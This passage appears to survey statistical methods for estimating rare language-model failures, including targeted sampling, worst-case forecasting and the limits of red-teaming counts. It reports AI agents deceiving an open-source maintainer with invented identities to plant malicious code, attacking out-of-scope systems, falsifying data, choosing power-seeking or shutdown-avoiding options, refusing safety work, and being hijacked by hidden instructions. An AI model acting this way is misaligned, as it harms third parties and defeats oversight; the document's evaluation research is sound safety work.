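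The savings were much smaller for more complicated events. The best overall saving was 35-fold when three chosen tokens had to appear in a particular order, and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. This was partly because these events were less rare, which left less to save. The rarest had a probability of about one in 800,000. For the most common, at about one in 150, training made the method use nearly 150 times as much computation as plain sampling.

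None of these events is a harmful act, although one set of tests measured how often a simple classifier would score a text as profane. Training a model towards a chosen token is easy because the model already calculates that token's probability. There is no such ready-made measure for an agent deleting important data. Yang and colleagues suggest training towards a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, and then counting only the cases that meet a strict definition of the event. In their early tests, the method still worked with a looser training signal of this kind, but the error grew as the signal matched the event less closely.

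### Splitting and merging partial replies

Another approach changes how evaluators allocate their samples but leaves the model as it is. Liu and colleagues adapted it from simulations of molecules. They start many replies at once, pause them at regular intervals, and group the partial replies by how likely each seems to end badly. The program then copies partial replies in groups that have too few and drops some from groups that have too many, so that each group enters the next stage with roughly the same number.

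Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 0.001. At the first pause, ten of them seem to be heading towards a harmful answer. These ten have a total weight of 0.01, and the other 990 have a total weight of 0.99. The program then gives each group 500 places. It fills the first group's places with about 50 copies of each of the ten partial replies, and gives every copy a weight of 0.01 divided by 500, or 0.00002. If five of these copies end in a harmful answer and no other replies do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000.

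The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, even at random. This is because every continuation comes from the original model, each group keeps its total weight, and the program randomly chooses which replies to copy within each group, in proportion to their weights. Good grouping makes the estimates vary less between runs.

The early text of a reply often gives little indication of how it will end. Liu and colleagues therefore start by grouping partial replies by the model's internal activity, which can carry signs of the ending, and later switch to the score that defines the event. They tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would find at least one such story in about 16% of runs. The best version of the splitting method found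 one in 97% of runs.

It was still only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, because many copies shared the same few beginnings and the estimates varied a lot from run to run, with a typical spread of about 1.6 times the true rate. Grouping by the score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

The researchers also tried three kinds of harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues. But the true rates were fairly high, between 0.25% and 3.8%. Plain sampling with the same number of replies would typically have been off by about 7% to 28%, so this test doesn't show much about the method's value for rare events.

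Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. An altered model that writes mostly one kind of harmful reply may almost never write a kind that the new definition adds. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxicity, which made the event more than six times as common, and reused their existing samples. The two methods that steer generation towards the event gave estimates about 60% too low, while the better versions of splitting were within about 2%. An evaluator who is still refining their definition of harm can go back to samples from splitting, much as Williams and colleagues went back to stored conversations.

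Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a different technique from physics. They begin with a complete text, cut it, and let the model write a new ending. A rule that favours unusual texts then decides whether to keep the new version, and the process repeats. When Yang and colleagues tried this on their own events, it found none of those rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 38% more computing time than a small run of their own method. They attribute this to each step changing the text only slightly, which makes it hard to reach a very different text that also contains the event.

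### How many replies before the first failure

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) ask how many times a model can answer a prompt before it gives an unsafe reply, a number they call the time-to-unsafe-sampling. If each reply has an independent chance p of being unsafe, the average is 1/p. If p is one in a million, the first unsafe reply comes after a million attempts on average, but it has a 10% chance of coming within about the first 105,000. An evaluator who knew p could therefore give 105,000 as a lower bound with 90% confidence.

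In practice, evaluators don't know p and may be able to sample only ten or so replies per prompt, so most prompts will produce no failures. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends with many patients still alive, because they know only that each survivor lived at least until then. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such incomplete, or "censored", observations.

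Davidov and colleagues first train a separate model to predict, from the prompt alone, a lower bound on how many samples it will take to get a failure. They then sample a fresh set of prompts, each up to a limit chosen in advance, and adjust the bounds until an estimated 10% of prompts or fewer produce a failure earlier than their bound. Some prompts don't get enough samples to check their bound, so they give more weight to the prompts that do. If prompts of some kind have a one-in-five chance of getting enough samples, each one that does counts five times.

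The guarantee holds for any language model, even if the first predictions were poor. It also holds if one reply influences the next, as may happen when a user asks a chatbot to try again. But it requires that future prompts come from the same population as those used for the correction, and that the evaluator set each sampling limit without looking at the replies.

The guarantee weakens when a few prompts are weighted heavily to represent many. If the correction uses 10,000 prompts, each with a weight of at most ten, the paper's formula reduces a nominal 90% guarantee to about 65%, allowing a 5% chance that the prompts were an unlucky draw. Davidov and colleagues therefore cap each prompt's weight and distribute their samples to keep the weights low. In tests with Llama 3.2 on prompts that tend to draw toxic text, they report more informative bounds than simpler approaches give.

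Such bounds could help a developer decide which prompts need stronger checks. But the 90% applies to prompts as a group, so the remaining 10% could include all the most dangerous ones. A bound also can't exceed the largest number of replies the evaluator is prepared to sample for at least some prompts. Checking a bound of 105,000 would require sampling 105,000 replies to a prompt unless a failure came first.

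### Access, model size and length

Importance sampling requires the probability of every token under both models, and in these studies it also required changing the model's internal activity or parameters. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside evaluators usually have it only for models with public parameters. Splitting needs less access because an evaluator can group partial replies by scoring their text, but this version did worse than plain sampling in the story test.

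The models in these studies are far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots, and it isn't clear how well the results carry over. For events of similar rarity in ten-token replies, Yang and colleagues needed about 350 samples with GPT-2 Small and about 1,450 with the larger Gemma-2. They suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be part of the reason, and two models are too few to show whether larger models generally need more samples.

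The replies were also short, at 50 tokens or fewer in the tests by Yang and colleagues. A model that reasons before it answers can write thousands of tokens, and an agent can go through many rounds of actions and responses. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason first. They give a formula for longer exchanges, which multiplies the weights from every turn and uses a simulated user for the other side of the conversation, but they haven't tested it. The product would also have many more factors that could be wrong.

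All these methods count a predefined event, although an altered model may reveal new ways for it to happen. Angell and colleagues add that a capable model with bad aims might cause harm in ways the judge would miss. Those replies would count as safe in the estimate, no matter how many samples the evaluator took.

The main advantage of targeted sampling over waiting for failures in use is that evaluators can get evidence before release. But an estimate, like a record without failures, applies to only one version of the model. After an update, the evaluator has to calculate new weights and may have to build a new proposal distribution.

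### When the wording changes

An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings kept the meaning and were not designed to get round safeguards. They resembled the ways different users might ask for the same thing. Even so, the chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude.

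For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful replies was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest of the 25 alternatives. If users used all 26 versions equally often, the average rate would be above 1%, about 80,000 times the original's rate. The one-in-8-million estimate is too low to confirm by brute-force sampling. The high estimates are better supported, because plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings also produced harmful replies, and did so after fewer attempts.

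The prompt can therefore be rare, as well as the reply. Wu and Hilton studied rare prompts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which much of the later work builds on. They estimated how often a random input would lead a model to produce one particular token. They always took the model's most probable next token, so only the input was random. They used importance sampling to look for inputs that produced the token, and also developed a method that uses the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally to produce an output.

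Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that both approaches have trouble with the rarest outputs. The search through inputs often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. The activation method splits each observed activation into two parts and recombines them, so 1,000 activations give a million combinations. The method assumes that the parts vary independently, which they may not, and its estimates for rare events tend to be too high.

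Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare output in stages. They start with a collection of activations and rank them by how close each comes to producing the chosen token. They discard those below a threshold, copy the rest, and make small random changes to the copies that keep them similar to ordinary activations. Then they raise the threshold and repeat. If a tenth of the collection passes each threshold, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million (0.1⁶).

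The changes follow a statistical description of ordinary activations, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that description fits very unusual cases. Parulekar and Liu tested the method on models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat the best earlier method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator screening for catastrophic failures may prefer overestimates.

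Random strings of tokens are still very different from the prompts people write. Angell and colleagues came closer to real use by estimating the risk for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and using the results to predict the worst case among the other 70%. Such predictions rely on how the highest-risk prompts in a small set are distributed, which the next section covers.

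## Forecasting the worst case from a small set of prompts

A model can be almost perfectly safe on most prompts but fail often on a few. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably include none of these, but a chatbot that receives billions of messages will get them regularly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to use a test that doesn't contain such prompts to predict how risky they will be.

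### How the forecast works

The method starts from each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model gives a harmful reply to that prompt. Prompts that all get a harmless reply in a test may have values of p ranging from one in a billion to one in 10,000, and the forecast uses these differences. Targeted sampling can reduce the compute needed to measure such small probabilities.

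Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier prompts. They rank the scores and estimate what share of all prompts would exceed each one. Among 1,000 test prompts, the highest score marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest roughly the top 1 in 100. They then fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, where S is the share of prompts above a given score:

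log S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Setting S to 1/n gives Q(n), the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper has a minus sign before b, which appears to be a slip.) To forecast the risk from the riskiest of a million prompts, the evaluator sets n to a million and converts the score back to a probability.

Suppose the top 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −log p (base 10) falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as prompts become ten times rarer. If the line stays straight, −log p will keep falling by a third each time prompts become another ten times rarer.

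| Rarity of the prompt | −log p | p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

An evaluator who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts would have only about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. The forecast is nevertheless that some prompts in wider use will fail more than 1% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that extrapolation has another advantage. It doesn't require any failures, whereas importance sampling deliberately causes many, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

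### Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The first, worst-query risk, is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. In the example, it is about 1.7% for 100,000 prompts, though the actual figure depends partly on which prompts happen to arrive. Worst-query risk matters most when an attacker can find a risky prompt and repeat it. At 1.7%, the attacker would need about 60 attempts on average to elicit the behaviour.

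Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the line in the example gives a frequency of about one in 2.6 million prompts. Prevalence differs because it also includes the occasional failures on prompts that don't exceed the threshold.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

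1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If the example's line held for all prompts, the aggregate risk would be about 12% for 100,000 prompts and 74% for a million, but the worst prompt in a million would typically cause a failure only 6.5% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk can be high when no single prompt is very risky. Aggregate risk is usually the most relevant of the three for a developer that can't tolerate even one failure.

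### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates how likely and how large events could be beyond anything yet observed, as *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) explains. One of its main results concerns the highest of many independent values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three types as the number of values grows. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of values above x is

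S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the inner term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and S(x) is almost equal to it. Taking logarithms gives log S ≈ −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line with a slope of −1/β.

The theory doesn't determine which of the three types the scores will follow. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type because of an analogy with training. When developers train language models, the logarithm of the prediction error tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. Searching through more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar line. This analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the case for it depends mainly on how well the line fits real data.

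Even scores of the Gumbel type can have a curved tail. Schwarzer and Niekum give the normal distribution as an example. The forecast will be too high if risk grows more slowly than the line as prompts get rarer, and too low if it grows faster. The ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts cover only a tenfold range of rarity, so a slight bend may not be visible there and still cause a large error in the forecast for prompts a thousand times rarer.

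### Tests on dangerous requests

For their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. The researchers removed prompts that already contained the key term in the answer, and calculated how likely each of four Anthropic models was to give a specific short answer. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst case in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

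The paper's introduction reports that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The detailed results, which don't list 900 among the test sizes, give 72% across all settings and an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

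The researchers compared their method with a simpler one, which fits a log-normal distribution to −log p for all the test prompts instead of fitting a line to the riskiest ten. The simpler method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

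An unbiased method would forecast too low about half the time, so the line tends to be cautious and forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to how the method assigns a share of prompts to each ranked score. They show that other ways of assigning the shares would remove this part on average, but not the random error.

The line also did better than the log-normal method on the other two quantities. Its average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude for behaviour frequency, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal method, and 1.3 for aggregate risk, compared with 2.5.

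Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed answer, which a developer can calculate without sampling any replies. But a model can word the same information in many ways, so this probability is lower than the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues regard the fixed answer as a limitation that their sampling method could remove. Parulekar and Liu also suggest using their estimates of rare outputs as inputs to the forecast.

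Jones and colleagues checked whether the fixed answer was suitable in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts per question and counted those that contained the key term anywhere. The worst-case forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the forecasts predicted the rise 75% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method works for much rarer failures, because the larger sets had at most 10,000 prompts and sampling 100 replies can't measure probabilities far below 1%.

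Angell and colleagues used a simpler formula to predict the worst case among their reworded requests. If a share F of prompts have a probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were reliable, but they covered only a little over twice as many requests as the researchers had measured. The researchers also split the rewordings at random, so the measured and predicted groups probably contained versions of the same requests.

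### Tests on power-seeking choices

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action. They generated about 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before a user's first message) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can offer to analyse existing policies or create new ones that shape how the agency governs.

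On individual questions, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18, when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

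Answers to multiple-choice questions are also weak evidence of how a model would act. A model may pick "create new policies" from two options yet never try to gain influence while working for a real agency, or pick the safer option and still misuse its access to files or accounts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may not reflect behaviour on more open-ended prompts. The experiment shows that the line can fit a second kind of data, but not how often an agent would seek power.

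In a third application, the researchers used forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options' worst-query risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### How far ten points can reach

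A forecast based on ten points can change a lot with small differences in the data. If the top 1-in-1,000 prompt in the earlier example had an elicitation probability of two in 10,000 instead of one, the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 prompt would rise from 1.7% to 3.9%. With half the original probability, the forecast would fall to 0.6%. Chance also affects which prompts enter the test, and a set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none from the true top 1 in 1,000.

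Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate in the misuse experiments, where the average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues suggest that future versions could check which extreme-value distribution fits best and attach a measure of uncertainty to each forecast. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* follows earlier statisticians in recommending that forecasts be probability distributions. A distribution would be particularly useful here because a developer might release a model if the worst-query risk were probably between 1% and 3%, but not if it could plausibly be 60%.

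The experiments covered sets at most about 1,000 times larger than the test, because the researchers had to measure the larger set to check the forecast. Going from 1,000 prompts to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT receives in a day would mean extrapolating to a set 2.5 million times larger. Jones and colleagues reply that forecasting for billions of prompts requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But the forecast would still extend about twice as far on that plot as in the experiments, so any curve in the tail could take it further off the line, and nobody could check the result before release. In the experiment with attack prompts, the forecasts also tended to be too high, by more the further they extended.

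### Kinds of prompt that the test misses

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the misuse experiments because the researchers drew both sets from the same pool. Even with a shared distribution, a small test can miss a whole kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is in a language in which the model rarely refuses. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, while a million prompts would include about ten. The ten highest scores in the test would then not reflect these prompts, and the forecast could be far too low.

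Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method independently on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Using prompts labelled toxic in the dataset, they measured the probability that each of eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, would begin its reply with an offensive word. For every model, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some of the sizes they tried. At each model's worst size, the true risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

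This was a severe test, because the ten highest of 44 scores are almost a quarter of the prompts, which is hardly a tail. With 5,000 prompts, the method on average overestimated four of the five measures that Schwarzer and Niekum tried on WildChat data. For one of them, the probability of starting with an offensive word, the average forecast for a set ten times larger was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by always adding the same safety margin.

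Forecasts are less accurate when real prompts differ from the test prompts. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a small model to keep a password secret and tried to extract it. When they made forecasts from the mildest kind of attack and checked them on other kinds, the average squared error was about 4.5 times higher than when they used the same mix of attacks for both. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 trials.

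Jones and colleagues hope that past prompts will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest building tests from earlier use or a small trial release. This seems reasonable for accidents in familiar tasks, although ordinary traffic also changes over time. It is less reasonable for attackers, who change their prompts in response to what the model does. An attacker searching deliberately may soon find a prompt that would almost never turn up by chance. Jones and colleagues accept that their method doesn't cover this case. They add that evaluators who search for failures can find some too rare ever to occur in use and still miss others.

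If common prompts reveal little about rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its risks are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the difference between the forecast from the test and the worst cases in the deployment. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and also made leaks much less likely.

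The first training attempts on the WildChat prompts ruined the models' ordinary replies. A gentler version left the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But training against a risk score can make the score a worse guide to safety, for example if a model learns to put the offensive word later in its reply. The training also needs scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, and the largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters.

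### Forecasting again during use

Jones and colleagues answer several of these objections mainly by proposing that developers keep forecasting after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among the prompts received so far and use it to update the line. With more prompts, the developer can check whether the scores have reached the straight part of the tail, and the data will reflect current use.

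This would provide feedback before a failure occurs. In the earlier example, the forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 10,000 prompts was about 0.2%. If the developer instead found a prompt with a probability of 5%, this would be strong evidence against the line, because if the line were correct, there would be less than a 2% chance of finding a prompt that risky among 10,000. The developer could then limit access or strengthen the model's safeguards, even if every user had so far received a harmless reply.

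Measuring elicitation probabilities for every message to a popular chatbot would take too much computation if each message required hundreds of extra replies. A developer could measure a random sample of messages, but would miss most of the riskiest ones. Using fixed answers would take less computation, but would cover only known behaviours. After updating the model, the developer could measure the same prompts again straight away, without waiting for new usage data.

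Evaluators could also apply the method to stored conversations before release. Williams and colleagues leave it to future work to estimate failures too rare to appear in their simulations. They also warn that a model with new abilities could fail in ways that no earlier conversation would trigger.

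## What red-teaming finds and why its counts are not rates

Red-teaming is a search, by people or machines, for inputs or situations that make a system fail. It can find failures that no stored conversation would trigger, and it can show within hours or days that a failure is possible and how it unfolds. It doesn't show how often the situation that triggers the failure will arise in use.

A test from July 2026 illustrates both points. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI was measuring hacking skill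 and had not anticipated behaviour this severe. Within four days of the first such action, it had proof that an agent could do this without instructions to deceive anyone, but it still cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

### Two factors in every failure rate

Suppose an evaluator sorts everything a system might face into separate situations. The overall failure rate is then a sum over all of them:

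failure rate = Σ (how common the situation is) × (how often the system fails in it)

Red-teaming informs only the second factor, and only for the situations that the testers try.

A hypothetical coding agent breaks its rules half the time when a task is impossible and its supervisor is unreachable. Those conditions occur together in one task in 10 million. The agent also deletes the wrong file in one of every 1,000 requests to tidy a folder, and such requests make up one task in 100. The first fault therefore occurs in one task in 20 million and the second in one in 100,000, or 200 times as often. A red team would probably find the first fault in a few tries, but it would need about 700 tidying requests for an even chance of seeing the second.

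The share of a red team's attempts that succeed is also a sum of this kind, except that the first factor is how often the testers chose each situation. If they spend another week on whatever worked best, the share goes up even though the system hasn't changed.

### Human testers

Many human red teams get a broad instruction to make the model misbehave and rely on their own creativity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a course text on measuring AI systems, calls this unstructured red-teaming. It is good at finding surprises, but nobody knows what share of the possible attacks the testers covered. In structured red-teaming, a plan lists the kinds of attack, the minimum number of attempts at each, how hard they should be, and what counts as a failure. This makes results from different models easier to compare, but the plan reflects what its writers thought worth testing rather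 than what users do.

How a red team divides its time affects what it finds, even when the total hours are the same. Fifty people who each spend an hour trying many kinds of attack will test a wider range than five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind, but the experts are more likely to find failures that take a long exchange to produce. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that Ganguli and colleagues showed in 2022 that the mix of failures a red team finds changes systematically with the effort it puts in.

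The rules for judging matter too, because a model that refuses every sensitive question will look robust. A good plan therefore includes harmless requests that the model should answer. Such limits are often poorly documented in safety testing generally. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 benchmarks described their blind spots.

### Automated attackers

A language model can write attacks far faster than people can. OpenAI trains attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using them to test GPT-6 Astra before release. The attackers wrote a fixed set of prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models. Those models refused these prompts less often than Astra did, which OpenAI says is to be expected because the prompts were aimed at them. The comparison therefore tends to exaggerate how much safer Astra is.

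Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. These prompts test whether Astra has learned to resist attacks in general or only the ones it trained on. They don't measure how often users will attempt such attacks, and OpenAI warns that the older models' scores do not represent real traffic.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieves. This rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker is allowed. Angell and colleagues similarly found far more failures with 10,000 replies per request than with one. Chouldechova and colleagues (2026), cited by Stanford AIMS Lab, sent an older Llama model undisguised harmful requests 50 times each, using highly random sampling. They got at least one harmful reply for 83% of the requests, which rivals the success rates of sophisticated attacks.

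Comparisons are more informative when they allow the same number of attempts against each model. Gray Swan, a company that tests how well models resist attacks, used 1,810 attacks containing hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This is good evidence that Astra resists those attacks better, but the chance that a web page will hijack a user's agent also depends on how many pages contain such instructions.

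Even with equal numbers of attempts, two models' results aren't comparable if the judge makes different mistakes on each. Suppose both models give harmful help in 5% of attacks, and the judge catches 90% of these cases. It wrongly flags 2% of the first model's harmless replies, which are short refusals, and 10% of the second's, which ramble. The measured rates will be 6.4% and 14%, so the second model will look more than twice as dangerous.

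### Auditing agents

In some newer tools, language models run the whole test. With Anthropic's open-source Petri, the investigator writes a short description of a situation. One model plays the user and simulates the software tools, changing its approach as the target model responds, and another model scores the transcript. Anthropic's Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, generates many situations that might bring it out, and measures how often the behaviour appears. That frequency is an average over the situations Bloom generated, so it does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

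In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage by having four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, where a misaligned model could undermine safety work. They found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research, although two of the models frequently refused to take part in safety work. The absence of confirmed sabotage puts an upper limit on how often the models sabotage research in scenarios like these, but it is much weaker evidence about real companies.

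Validating an auditing agent is harder than validating a fixed set of prompts, because a simulated tool may respond in ways that a real one wouldn't. The target model may also notice the difference and change its behaviour, which the next section covers. It helps to check whether a failure found in simulation also occurs outside it. AISI modelled its next test on attacks that agents had already attempted against real open-source projects, so it had evidence from the start that the behaviour occurs outside simulation.

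### Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute

In the July test, AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. The 19 actions are a poor basis for a rate, since most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Counting runs instead gives 10 out of 122, or 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not entirely independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

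The interval applies to further runs of the same challenge under the same conditions and with the same mix of models, which strongly affects the rate. AISI reports that 43 of the runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, and that all of Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run. The other nine runs with unsanctioned actions used Mythos 5, giving it a rate of 21%, compared with 3% for Sol. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the overall rate would have been more than twice as high.

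The conditions were also unusual. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond the intended task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably encourage rule-breaking, though some agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed. Very few users give an agent an apparently impossible hacking task with open internet access and no filters, and the 4% to 15% range doesn't measure how many do.

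AISI then used an internal version of Petri to test a pre-release copy of GPT-6 Astra. The agent faced difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Language models simulated every tool, so the agent could not reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

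The attack rate depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's system card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was out of bounds. After AISI made the limits more explicit, there were 2 in 500 (0.4%). The 12% is lower than the published 29.2%, presumably because it covers a different set of scenarios or counts attacks differently. Estimating a real-world rate would require knowing how often operators leave such limits unstated.

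Different tests can rank the same two models in opposite orders. OpenAI planted a vulnerable service outside the permitted target in some of its hardest hacking tasks and counted how often each model attacked it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, counted how often the models falsified data in a simulated research task.

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol failed | GPT-6 Astra failed |
|---|---|---|
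| Planted service near a very hard hacking task (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying data in simulated research (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Simulated attack on outside software (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

If we compare only the first and last rows and assume that each rate holds in real use, Astra would cause fewer failures overall as long as the first situation was at least 0.41 times as common as the last (the 22.9-point gap in AISI's test divided by the 55.4-point gap in the first row). If it was rarer than that, Sol would cause fewer. More red-teaming could not settle which model would cause fewer, because that depends on how people use the models.

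Even a 100% success rate has this limitation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later hacking test in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened simulated network in every completed run. But nobody was defending the network, some protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

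### Turning a search into a probability

If testers knew how common each situation was and how much they had oversampled it, they could correct their counts by importance sampling. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* for two simulated systems, a racing car that must not hit a wall and a humanoid body that must not fall over. Each run began from a randomly drawn track or standing pose. Drawing these starting conditions took almost no compute, while running the agent took a lot, so the researchers knew how common each situation was without having to run the agent.

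They needed a way to pick out risky starts, but the finished humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 runs, which gave them hardly any failures to learn from. They therefore trained a predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which had failed much more often during training. To find a failure, they drew many starts, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median search took 33 runs for the humanoid, compared with 110,000 using random starts, and five for the car, compared with 1,000.

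To estimate the failure rate, the researchers drew starts at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A start with a predicted risk of 4% has a 20% chance of being kept, and one with a risk of 0.01% has a 1% chance, so a failure on the first counts a twentieth as much as a failure on the second. The square root keeps low-risk starts in the sample often enough that a rare failure on one of them doesn't get an enormous weight.

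Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 runs. Random testing needed 510,000, or 34 times as many. To find a single failure, random testing needed more than 3,000 times as many runs. Even with a good predictor, estimating the rate took about 450 times as many runs as finding one failure. The researchers could check their estimates against 20 million random runs of the humanoid and 5 million of the car, but evaluators of large language models can rarely make such a check.

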